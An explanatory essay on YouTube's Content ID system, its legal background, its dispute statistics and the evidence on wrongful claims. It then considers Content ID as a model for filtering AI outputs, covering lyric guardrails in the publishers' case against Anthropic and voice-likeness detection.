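# YouTube's Content ID as a precedent for AI output filtering and training-data licensing

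## How Content ID works and why YouTube built it

Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007, automatically matches uploaded videos against audio and video files that approved rights holders supply. Rights holders can block a matching video, but they mostly leave it up and collect the advertising revenue. The system is relevant to artificial intelligence because of two proposals. The first is that AI companies should check their models' outputs against a database of protected works before users receive them, roughly as YouTube checks uploads. The second is that AI companies should pay the owners of the works on which they train their models, and in 2025 record labels asked for a system resembling Content ID.

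Waleed Diab, YouTube's head of business development for recorded music, also makes this connection. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026), he presents YouTube's experience with Content ID as the basis for several new measures, including a tool that finds AI imitations of an artist's singing voice.

### The law behind the system

A pop song carries at least two copyrights. One covers the composition and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers a particular recording and usually belongs to a record label. Owners and expiry dates can differ by country. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a draft study of Content ID (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), gives the typical term for a recording as 95 years from publication in the United States and 70 in the European Union. In both places, a composition generally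 stays in copyright until 70 years after the composer's death. A recording of a Beethoven symphony made last year is therefore under copyright, even though anyone may perform the symphony itself.

US law also allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use, for example by a critic or a parodist. Courts look mainly at the purpose of the copying, its proportionality and its effect (Sag, *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, 2017), so the same thirty seconds of a song may infringe copyright in one video and be lawful in another.

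Websites that host other people's uploads also have to deal with users who constantly infringe copyright. Congress addressed this in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which gives hosts a safe harbour from liability for what their users post. To qualify, a host must, among other conditions, remove material when a rights holder sends a formal takedown notice and have a policy against repeat infringers. An uploader who thinks the notice is wrong can send a counter notification, and the host then restores the material unless the rights holder goes to court. This takes time. In 2008 YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements after what Sag calls dubious copyright claims, and did not restore them for ten days.

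The safe harbour does not require a host to look for infringement. Grosse Ruse-Khan points out in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (2020) that it may even discourage hosts from looking, because a host that monitors uploads may learn of an infringement and become liable for failing to act on it.

### Why YouTube built it anyway

In March 2007 the media company Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion, saying it had found more than 150,000 unauthorised clips of its programmes on the site. Record labels were also threatening to sue. YouTube began trials of its matching system that June, and Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of its owner Google, regarded the technology as necessary for resolving such cases. The Viacom suit cannot fully explain why YouTube built the system, since YouTube had already agreed in 2006 to license audio-recognition technology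 from a company called Audible Magic. But the suit made YouTube's legal risk clear, because one of the issues in dispute was whether YouTube qualified for the safe harbour at all. Viacom and Google settled in 2014 on undisclosed terms.

YouTube also stood to make money from Content ID. Grosse Ruse-Khan accepts that platforms want to avoid lawsuits and get ahead of new legislation, but he gives most weight to revenue. A platform that leaves a popular video up and sells advertising against it usually keeps a share, which he puts at around 40 to 50 per cent for YouTube. Google had spent more than $100 million on Content ID by 2018. I think fear of litigation explains the timing of the launch better than the size of the investment that followed.

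Sag calls arrangements like Content ID "DMCA-plus" agreements, meaning private deals between platforms and large rights holders that go beyond what the DMCA requires. Their terms are set by contracts and software settings, so YouTube can change them without a change in the law. European legislators later moved the law in the same direction. Under a 2019 directive, a platform such as YouTube escapes liability only if it makes best efforts to obtain licences and prevents people from uploading removed works again.

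### From upload to claim

Suppose a parent uploads a film of a birthday party with a hit song playing in the background. The song's label has already sent YouTube a reference file, normally the full recording, along with the title, the artist and the countries in which the label owns the rights. YouTube has computed a fingerprint from that file, a compact numerical summary that lets a computer recognise copies of the recording. It now computes a fingerprint of the party film and compares the two fingerprints.

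How much has to match is partly up to the label. According to YouTube's *Best practices for references*, a rights holder can set a threshold as a length of time or a percentage, measured against either the upload or the reference file, and can specify a match in the audio, the picture or both. It can also send doubtful matches to its own staff for review. If the party film meets the label's conditions, Content ID places a claim on it. A claim is not a legal notice. It applies whichever policy the label has chosen:

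- block, which stops people from watching the video;
- monetise, which leaves it online with advertising and gives the label the revenue, or sometimes a share of it;
- track, which leaves it online and gives the label its viewing figures.

The policy can vary by country, so the film might carry advertisements in the United States and be unavailable in Germany. According to YouTube's *Using Content ID*, all this happens before the video appears on the site. Content ID also scans older uploads whenever a rights holder adds new material, starting with recent and popular videos, so a film that has been online for years can suddenly receive a claim.

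If a guest sang the song with a guitar instead of someone playing the record, the film would contain the publisher's composition but not the label's recording. Arnórsson and colleagues describe a patent by Google employees that covers this case. The system first looks for a matching recording. If it finds none, it compares a second fingerprint, calculated from the melody, and a match can produce a claim for the composition's owner. One video can receive both kinds of claim because different owners have separate entries in the database. A publisher can also link its composition to the label's recording to receive royalties when only the recording matches.

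If the label prefers to monetise the video and the publisher prefers to block it, YouTube applies the more restrictive policy, according to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that YouTube treats new vertical videos of up to three minutes as Shorts, and blocks any Short longer than a minute that has an active claim, whatever the rights holder's policy. If the parent had filmed two minutes of the party with the phone held upright, YouTube would have blocked the video even though the label was willing to leave it online.

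None of these steps tests whether the use is lawful. A fingerprint can show that a song is present, but not whether the person using it is mocking it, is reviewing it or has paid for a licence. Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube also doesn't require rights holders to supply a copyright's expiry date. It relies on rights holders to update their entries when a work enters the public domain, and on uploaders to object if the entries haven't been updated.

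### What an uploader can do

The parent can accept the claim, remove it by muting or replacing the song or cutting the scene, or dispute it. Valid grounds for a dispute include having the necessary rights, fair use or another exception, and a mistake by the system.

The dispute goes to the rights holder that made the claim. It has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or send a takedown notice, and if it does nothing the claim lapses. If it reinstates the claim, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the rights holder then has seven days to respond. It cannot reinstate the claim again, so it must either release it or send a takedown notice, which moves the dispute from YouTube's private system to the legal process Congress designed.

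The risk to the uploader also rises at this stage. A valid takedown notice removes the video and, unlike an ordinary claim, puts a copyright strike on the channel. A strike expires after 90 days if the uploader completes YouTube's copyright course, but a channel with three active strikes is subject to termination, according to YouTube's *Understand copyright strikes*. Some rights holders schedule the removal for a week later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal, though the claim then stays in place. An uploader who persists can send a counter notification, and the rights holder then has ten US business days to show that it has begun legal action.

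If a video is blocked, the uploader can skip the first dispute and go straight to the appeal, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. This cuts the wait from 30 days to seven, but a strike could also come sooner.

YouTube lets claimants judge objections to their own claims. It explains in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine what counts as fair use. This explanation has some merit, since even courts find fair use hard. YouTube does screen takedown notices and reject some, but an uploader who wants a binding ruling on fair use must still go through two reviews by the claimant, risk a strike and then wait to be sued.

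If both sides want to earn from the video, YouTube holds the advertising revenue during a dispute and pays it to whoever prevails. YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes* states that an uploader who disputes within five days of the claim protects all the revenue from the day the claim began, while one who waits longer protects only what the video earns from the date of the dispute. For a video that draws most of its audience in the first week, a slow response can cost the uploader most of the income. Until 2016, a disputed video earned nothing for either side.

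### Scale and access

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to its transparency report as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Content ID accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on the site. Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90 per cent of the claims. Uploaders disputed 0.51 per cent of them and won about two thirds of those disputes. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1 per cent of these led to a lawsuit.

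Content ID payments to rights holders had passed $12 billion by December 2024, up from a little over $9 billion two years earlier, according to YouTube. That is roughly $1.5 billion a year, so the true total must now be well above $12 billion, though YouTube's report for 2025 still gives that figure.

Very few organisations make all these claims. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, an average of more than half a million claims per active user. By comparison, 295,531 rights holders sent removal requests through YouTube's public web form. Almost all Content ID claims are automatic, but rights holders placed about 6.9 million by hand in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

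YouTube deliberately limits how many rightsholders can use Content ID. To qualify, an applicant must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people frequently upload, and must have the staff to manage a complicated system. YouTube's main argument is that a bad reference file can generate claims against thousands of videos, while a bad takedown notice affects only one or a handful. It gives the example of a news channel that supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover from NASA, the US space agency, as a reference file. The channel ended up making claims against other broadcasters that had used the footage, and against NASA itself.

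The company also points to its public web form, where its reviewers judged that more than 6 per cent of the videos named in removal requests in 2025 were subject to likely false ownership claims, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. The comparison supports some kind of vetting but does not show how strict it should be, because YouTube lets only selected rights holders use the more powerful tools, and a low rate of abuse among them is to be expected.

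Smaller owners who cannot use Content ID directly have two alternatives. More than three million channels can use a simpler program, the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of their videos and lets them request removal but not collect the advertising revenue. To collect revenue, they need an intermediary with access to Content ID, such as a music distributor or a rights-management firm, which makes claims on their behalf for a fee or a share of the proceeds. Some small owners have complained to the US Copyright Office that they are shut out of Content ID or cannot afford comparable technology. Arnórsson and colleagues caution against assuming that every owner who doesn't use Content ID has been excluded, since an independent musician whose songs rarely appear in other people's videos may reasonably decide that the income would not cover the cost.

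## Lenz v. Universal and the evidence on wrongful claims

The best-known lawsuit over a wrongful removal from YouTube began a few months before Content ID launched. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video of her two young children in the kitchen, with Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" playing loudly in the background. In the video she asks her 13-month-old son what he thinks of the music, and he bobs up and down. That June Universal, which enforced Prince's rights in his compositions, sent YouTube a takedown notice, and YouTube removed the video.

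Lenz v. Universal concerned a takedown notice that followed human review, although the case often comes up in arguments about Content ID. According to the appeal court's opinion, an assistant in Universal's legal department searched YouTube every day for Prince's songs and watched the results. He passed over videos with a second or less of a song, or with so much noise that nobody could recognise it. He listed a video if the song was recognisable and either took up a significant part of the video or was the video's focus. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use. The assistant recognised "Let's Go Crazy" at once and added Lenz's video to a notice that named more than 200 others, without asking whether her use was lawful.

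Lenz sent a counter notification. Universal objected that it lacked a required statement under penalty of perjury, and she had to find lawyers and send another. YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it. She then sued under section 512(f) of the DMCA, which makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes copyright.

### A duty to consider fair use

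A takedown notice must state that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, its agent nor "the law" has authorised the use. Universal argued that the law does not "authorise" fair use but only excuses it as an infringement. In September 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument and held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice.

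The court then made the duty hard to enforce. Following its own precedent, it held that a sender needs only a subjective good-faith belief. Universal could be liable if it had ignored fair use or only pretended to consider it, and the court left that question to a jury. But a sender who sincerely concludes that a use is unfair escapes liability even if the conclusion is unreasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers represented Lenz, objects that this gives senders no reason to learn what fair use is.

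Law professor Eric Goldman made a similar point in a 2015 blog post, *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*. He imagined a sender testifying that he had thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. The uploader couldn't disprove this without something like an internal memo admitting that the use was fair.

Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, agreed that senders must consider fair use, but he would have held them to their assertion that the material infringes. In his view, a sender who makes that assertion without considering fair use, and turns out to be wrong, has knowingly misrepresented the facts. He warned that if senders could remove works without meaningful consideration, "the viability of the concept of fair use itself is in jeopardy".

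In the 2015 opinion, the judges also wrote, "without passing judgment", that computer algorithms appeared to be a good-faith way to process large volumes of material while still considering fair use. Their example was a program that flags an upload only if its audio and video both match the same work and that work makes up nearly all of the upload. Such a program would not have flagged Lenz's video, because the footage was her own. Goldman worried that later courts would repeat the general approval of algorithms and forget the strict example. In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion without the passage, so the final ruling leaves open whether copyright holders can rely on software to consider fair use.

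The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the parties settled in 2018, before a jury could decide whether Universal had done enough to consider fair use. A victory for Lenz would have changed little for Content ID because, as Goldman pointed out, section 512(f) applies to takedown notices and not to removals under private arrangements. A rights holder that places a Content ID claim on a video therefore has no duty under Lenz to consider fair use. The duty arises only if a dispute leads the rights holder to send a takedown notice, and few disputes get that far.

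### What a match leaves out

EFF set out the fullest case against Content ID in *Unfiltered* (2020), which draws on interviews with three established video makers. It argues that a match cannot show the purpose of a use, and also that Content ID in effect limits how long an extract can be, although the law sets no such limit. A parody may need a whole song, and a reviewer may need the long passage that best illustrates a criticism.

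Video makers therefore edit their videos to avoid Content ID matches. Harry Brewis, who makes long video essays, wanted to publish a two-and-a-half-hour review of the animated series *RWBY*, whose owner automatically blocked any match. He tested the review by uploading it in 20-minute pieces, and every piece passed. The full video then received claims, and each new edit received different ones. He eventually cut every clip to five seconds or less, after a week and a half of extra work and $1,000 in legal fees. Todd Nathanson, who reviews pop music, leaves in the clips he needs and lets record labels collect the advertising revenue. Fair use would entitle him to keep the money, but he can live on direct payments from his audience.

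EFF also argues that fear of a strike deters people from disputing claims. A dispute draws the rights holder's attention to the video, and YouTube's help page, *Learn about copyright claims*, warns that a dispute without a valid reason may lead to the video's removal and a strike. A person whose income depends on their channel may sensibly accept a wrongful claim to avoid a small chance of losing it.

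In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion in which two music experts from opposite sides of the "Blurred Lines" lawsuit explained how they compare songs in copyright cases. They played extracts, and Content ID flagged the video. The school's copyright specialists were sure the use was lawful, but they could not work out whether the school would lose its channel if it challenged the claims and lost. They asked YouTube through personal contacts but never got an answer to that question. The claims later disappeared without explanation.

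If copyright lawyers could not tell what they risked by disputing a claim, an ordinary uploader is unlikely to be able to. But the example doesn't show how often such claims occur, and EFF's interviewees all work with other people's films and music, so they encounter Content ID far more than most uploaders do. In 2022, after EFF wrote, YouTube cut the time for answering an appeal from 30 days to seven.

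Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators in the European Union and found similar behaviour. Most censored themselves, avoided certain material or altered their work before posting it. When a creator cuts a lawful clip in advance, Content ID has nothing to match, so the loss appears in no statistics, including counts of wrongful claims.

### Few errors, or few objections?

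According to TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, a small share of the total. They won two thirds of these disputes, or about 8.7 million. That is nearly 24,000 a day, but only about 0.35 per cent of all the year's claims.

These outcomes don't reliably show who was right, because the rights holder decides them by responding or not responding. The 8.7 million must include some valid claims that rights holders didn't defend, and some of the 4.2 million uploaders who lost must have had a good case.

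YouTube's report for the second half of 2023 described disputes as rare and said that its process offers "real recourse" when they occur. This seems to imply that Content ID makes few mistakes, because people would object more often if it made many. Paul Keller, a copyright policy researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from YouTube's first such report in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021).

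The disagreement is about the 2.49 billion claims that nobody disputed. If 1% of them were wrongful, that would add about 25 million wrongful claims, nearly three times the number that uploaders overturned. The totals are consistent with that rate, but also with much lower or higher ones.

YouTube's breakdown for late 2023 gives a better idea of where people stop objecting.

| Stage, July to December 2023 | Number | Share |
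|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputed, or taken straight to appeal | 4,274,678 | 0.42% of claims |
| Disputes the uploader lost | 1,405,147 | 34% of disputes |
| Lost disputes with no appeal | 1,320,482 | 94% of lost disputes |
| Appeals, including those taken directly | 179,008 | |
| Appeals the uploader won | 97,175 | 54% of appeals |
| Failed appeals that the uploader cancelled, or whose video the uploader deleted | 68,347 | 84% of failed appeals |
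| Failed appeals that ended in a removal | 13,486 | 16% of failed appeals |

Nearly everyone who lost a dispute gave up, even though more than half of appeals succeeded. By 2025 the success rate for appeals was 75 per cent. When an appeal failed, most uploaders withdrew it or deleted the video, as someone trying to avoid a strike would. This fits EFF's account, but it is also consistent with people dropping weak cases and pursuing strong ones.

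The risk of a strike was lower than uploaders might have feared. Only about one challenge in 320 ended in a removal after a failed appeal, and YouTube describes removals at the earlier dispute stage as very rare. But that rate is low partly because many uploaders backed down. If none had, up to 46 per cent of appeals could have ended in a removal.

Indifference probably also explains why many uploaders don't dispute claims. Most claims leave the video online, and many uploaders would have earned nothing from advertising anyway. Uploaders object much more often when they lose the video. In 2025 they contested 9.9 per cent of removals made through YouTube's public web form, against 0.51 per cent of Content ID claims. Part of that gap reflects the larger number of false requests on the web form, but uploaders also have more reason to contest a removal and less to fear from doing so, because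 they have already received the strike.

The low dispute rate is therefore weak evidence that Content ID is accurate. It is no better as evidence that the system is usually wrong, because people presumably choose to dispute the claims they expect to win.

### An independent test

Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune* (2025), avoided this problem by uploading several thousand videos in private mode and recording which ones received Content ID claims. They report rates of 45 per cent for both over-enforcement (claims on videos that should not have received them) and under-enforcement (no claim where there should have been one).

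The audit's rates describe how Content ID treated the researchers' test videos. The share of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims that are wrongful also depends on what people upload, so the 45 per cent rate cannot be applied to that total. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos with music, of which 900 should receive a claim and 100 should not. At the audit's rates, Content ID would correctly claim 495 of the first group and wrongly claim 45 of the second, so about 8 per cent of its claims would be wrongful. If only ten of the 1,000 videos should not receive a claim, the figure would be below 1 per cent.

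Even so, a 45 per cent chance of a claim is alarming for someone who uploads music that nobody should be claiming. Such uploaders are hard to see in the dispute figures because far more people used a current hit and had no grounds to object.

Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrongful claims mainly to copyright trolls, who claim rights they do not have, rather than to the matching technology, which they call advanced. They also found that major labels use Content ID more effectively than independent ones and get better enforcement as a result, mainly because of YouTube's rules on access. Content ID also failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection, so a recording could draw a claim in a country where it was free to use.

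On this evidence, YouTube's access rules are too strict for many independent labels, which are left with poor coverage, but too loose to keep out people with false claims. Simply admitting more rights holders would help with the first problem and probably worsen the second. Better fingerprints would solve neither, because a fingerprint identifies a recording, not its owner.

YouTube uses software and human reviewers to check reference files. In one example it gives, a talk show supplies a whole episode as a reference file, including a clip from a guest's new film, and the file triggers a claim on the film-maker's own upload. If YouTube flags a file and the rights holder does not respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. Those releases are also corrections, and they don't require an uploader to file a dispute.

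### Claims by people who own nothing

Wrongful claims can enter Content ID through intermediaries. In *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), Music Business Worldwide reports that someone used the distributor Vydia's Content ID access to place claims on videos by Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Someone had also uploaded AI-generated covers of Campbell's songs to her Spotify profile, but Vydia's founder said AI played no part in the copyright claims.

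Samantha Shokin's case shows the same weakness in takedown notices. Shokin, a writer and musician, had recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko". Anyone may perform the song, but the recording was hers. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that a company called Media Nov Records sent a takedown notice for the recording in October 2026, when it had 125,000 views on YouTube. YouTube removed the video and put a strike on her channel.

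Media Nov runs about 500 YouTube channels. The ones that the news site 404 Media examined held hundreds of videos of looping electronic music over AI-generated pictures. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that the company's website gives its founding year as 1996, but the Irish register shows that it was incorporated in October 2025, years after Shokin made her recording. The company advertises automated takedown notices and AI that recognises its clients' music. It would not tell 404 Media which work in its catalogue had supposedly matched Shokin's.

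Shokin sent two counter notifications, and YouTube rejected both, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason. It told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov, which did not reply. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from 404 Media, and YouTube restored the video about a day later.

YouTube did not accept Shokin's counter notifications, so Media Nov never had to choose between suing and letting the video return. In late 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21.4 per cent of the counter notifications it received about removals. Some of the others surely deserved rejection, such as those from people who thought that crediting the owner was enough. But YouTube turned Shokin away twice, so its screening also rejects some people who own their recordings.

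### The European ruling

Lenz concerns what the sender of a notice must consider, while European law addresses the filter itself. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires platforms to keep infringing works off their services. *Mandate to overblock* (Dergacheva, 2023) recounts that thousands of people marched against the directive that spring. Critics predicted that it would force platforms to filter uploads automatically.

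Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the parts of Article 17 that led to filtering. The court refused in April 2022, in case C-401/19. It accepted that large platforms would have to use automatic filters, but held that a filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. It also held that the law cannot require a platform to block material if the platform would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that the material was unlawful.

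The court did not set an acceptable error rate or explain how a filter should recognise a parody. The most obvious way to comply is to block automatically only when an upload consists almost entirely of someone else's work, and to leave shorter extracts online until a person reviews them. This is close to the example the American judges gave in 2015 and deleted in 2016.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether platforms comply. *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) describes a study of removals in Germany and France that used a sample of 83,676 videos. YouTube attributed many of the removals to "unknown reasons" or to the deletion of the uploader's account. The researchers argue that copyright enforcement often lay behind these removals, since repeated strikes can close an account. Accounts also close for other reasons,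 so the number of copyright removals is uncertain, and how many of those videos were lawful is even less certain.

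## Filtering what AI models produce

An output filter treats a chatbot's answer roughly as Content ID treats an upload. It compares the answer with an index of protected works before the user receives it, and blocks the answer if the match is close enough. The two systems are most alike when someone asks for the lyrics of a known song, and much less alike when someone asks for a new song in a famous singer's voice.

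### From request to refusal

A developer that wants to stop its chatbot from reciting a hit song needs an index that contains the song. Rights holders could supply it, as they supply reference files to YouTube. The developer could also build the index from its own training data, since a model can memorise only what it trained on. An index built this way would cover a songwriter who could never qualify for Content ID, but the developer could not learn from it who owns the song or whether the copyright has expired.

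The simplest comparison looks for identical runs of words. Suppose the filter stores every run of eight consecutive words in the lyric. A 15-word passage contains eight such runs, and an exact copy matches all of them. If the model changes only the eighth word, none of the runs match, because every run includes that word.

Fingerprints like YouTube's tolerate more alteration and work for sound and pictures. Learned similarity tolerates still more. A neural network turns each work into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to works that people would find alike, and the filter measures how close the output's list is to those in the index. This can catch a lyric with a dozen words swapped, but it can also flag a new song that covers the same theme in similar language without infringing anything.

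Each method produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the filter acts. The filter can then block the output, cut it short or make the model try again, perhaps with an instruction to summarise. Developers can also screen the user's request before the model responds, or train the model to decline. A user cannot easily tell which of these has happened.

Filtering AI output for near-copies closely resembles Content ID and has the same main weakness. The filter cannot distinguish a critic who wants a verse to analyse from a fan who wants a free lyric sheet.

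Content ID's matching approach works poorly for other outputs. A picture of a cartoon character in a new pose matches no existing picture, but it may infringe because copyright can protect a character. A picture of a new character in the same studio's style may score just as high for similarity and still be lawful, because copyright does not protect a style. A paraphrase may or may not infringe. A cloned voice can sing a new song without copying any existing recording or composition. No similarity threshold can sort these cases correctly, because the more similar output is sometimes the lawful one.

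### Why most flags could be wrong

Most of what people ask a general chatbot to write, such as emails and code, doesn't copy anyone's song or novel. Because infringement is so rare, even an accurate filter can flag more legitimate outputs than infringing ones.

If a chatbot produces 10 million outputs a day and 0.1 per cent of them infringe copyright, 10,000 outputs a day are infringing. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 9,900 infringing outputs and 99,900 lawful ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be right. Checking the flags by hand, at a minute each, would take 1,830 hours of work a day while users waited for their answers.

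Content ID starts from a better position, because a video that contains a hit song usually does contain somebody's property.

The developer can raise the threshold so that the filter acts only on closer matches. The table shows how that might work, again with assumed figures. The second row is the example above.

| Threshold | Infringing outputs caught | Lawful outputs flagged | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Flags that are right | Infringing outputs missed a day |
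|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9% | 5% | 9,990 | 499,500 | 2% | 10 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% | 100 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% | 1,000 |
| Very high | 70% | 0.01% | 7,000 | 999 | 88% | 3,000 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one lets through about 100 more lawful outputs for each additional infringing one. The next step up lets through only four or five more lawful outputs for each additional infringing one. How far to raise the threshold depends on a non-technical judgment about how much worse a missed copy is than a wrongful refusal.

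A developer can also raise the share of correct flags by checking only the outputs most likely to infringe. Suppose the filter checks only answers to requests for lyrics, and one in ten of those would infringe. With the error rates from the original example, 92 per cent of flags would be correct. A real filter that looks for long runs of identical words should also wrongly flag far fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary outputs, because an email rarely shares a whole verse with a song by accident. The 9 per cent figure is therefore a much stronger objection to broad filters, especially those that rely on learned similarity, than to a narrow filter for verbatim copies.

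Wrongful refusals also do fairly little harm. A refused user loses an answer, while a YouTube uploader can lose a video, its income and eventually the channel. If the filter makes the model try again, the user may still get something useful, such as a summary of the song.

### What developers have agreed to

Song lyrics are a good first example because they are short and people often want them word for word. In October 2023, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over lyrics to 500 songs. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would bind Anthropic while the case continued. The two sides settled one part of that request in the *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025.

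Anthropic agreed to keep its existing "guardrails" on lyrics and to apply consistent ones to the inputs and outputs of future models. It may change them as long as it does not materially weaken them. If the publishers find that Claude still reproduces their lyrics, "in whole or in part", they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must investigate and then explain how and when it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also go back to the judge.

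The agreement does not set a threshold or an acceptable error rate, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. It also did not resolve the larger dispute over whether Anthropic may train on the lyrics.

In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that its training was fair use and that it had strengthened its guardrails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard arguments on 21 October without ruling.

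At that hearing, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If she is right, a filter that blocks every borrowed line will block some lawful songs. At a later hearing, covered in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. A developer would need the same answers to decide what its filter should allow.

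The US Copyright Office has given developers a legal reason to filter. In its report on AI training, the Office counts effective guardrails in favour of fair use, because copying a whole work to train a model is easier to justify if the public cannot retrieve the work from the model. The report does not bind courts, and its status is unclear. The Office released a "pre-publication" version on 9 May 2025 and had not issued a final one by that July, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). By then the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office.

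The European Union went further, though its rules here are voluntary too. The copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner", as quoted by COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain.

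Those last four words leave room, in principle, for quotation and parody. A filter that measures only similarity cannot apply them, so a signatory has to choose a threshold and accept some errors. COMMUNIA also notes that the final text dropped a measure aimed at memorisation inside the model, which leaves developers free to concentrate on outputs. The European Commission has since brought signatories together to compare methods. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* reports that they discussed safeguards in data selection and training as well as in the finished product.

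### Faces and voices on YouTube

YouTube has extended its system to imitations, which output filters handle badly. Many artists already use YouTube's likeness detection tool to find AI-generated videos that show their faces. On 4 December 2026 the company began introducing a version for singing voices, as Diab announced. Artists or their representatives opt in, and the tool scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates the artist's voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the video up.

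Flynn (2026) points out in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists cannot yet monetise the videos that the voice tool finds, whereas rights holders can monetise those found by Content ID. Diab told her that control has to come first and "may lead to future opportunities".

Content ID looks for a particular recording or composition, while likeness detection has to recognise a person in a song that the person never sang. YouTube lets the artist decide how to respond, who may object to a fake duet but enjoy a fan's joke. Content ID would normally apply the same policy to both. Likeness detection works only after someone has published an imitation on YouTube, so it does nothing about imitations that circulate elsewhere and does not stop models from producing them.

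On the same day, YouTube announced that it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from the shared pool of subscription revenue, though they can still earn advertising revenue. Musicians who use AI tools, including Google's own music generator Lyria, as an aid remain eligible for both. The streaming service Tidal is stricter and will ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December, according to Flynn.

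Under the payout rule, a fully AI-generated track loses its share of subscription money even if it resembles no existing song, while a human cover version keeps its share. YouTube therefore has to determine how a track was made, which it can't do by matching the track against reference files. If it mistakes a human-made track for an AI-generated one, it would take income from the working musicians the rule is meant to help.

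### Who gets to object

A YouTube uploader can see a claim and dispute it, although the claimant decides the dispute. Someone who receives a refusal from a chatbot usually has no comparable process. For example, a songwriter might paste in her own published lyrics and ask for a translation. If the filter matches them to its index, she may get a refusal that doesn't identify the matching work, and she has no way to prove that it is hers. If the filter makes the model try again instead, she may get a loose summary and conclude that the model translates badly. She can rephrase the request or try another company's model, which will be enough for many people, but neither corrects the filter.

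The Concord agreement likewise gives users no way to report lawful requests that the guardrails block, although it lets the publishers report lyrics that get through. Anthropic will therefore hear about missed copies from well-funded opponents who can return to court, but about wrongful refusals mostly through scattered complaints. YouTube's dispute figures are hard to interpret, but they did show that millions of claims were overturned. If users can't contest refusals, there will be no comparable record of an AI filter's mistakes.

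Developers could fix some of this with little work. A refusal could name the matching work and offer a button for "this is mine" or "I'm quoting it for a review", and the company could publish how often people press it. Some users would lie, as some YouTube uploaders do. But a chatbot's answer goes first to one person, so a false claim to a chatbot does less damage than one that puts a pirated film in front of millions.

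### Who made the copy

YouTube's safe harbour covers videos that its users upload. When a chatbot user asks a question, the developer's own model generates the answer, so it is hard to see how the same protection could cover it.

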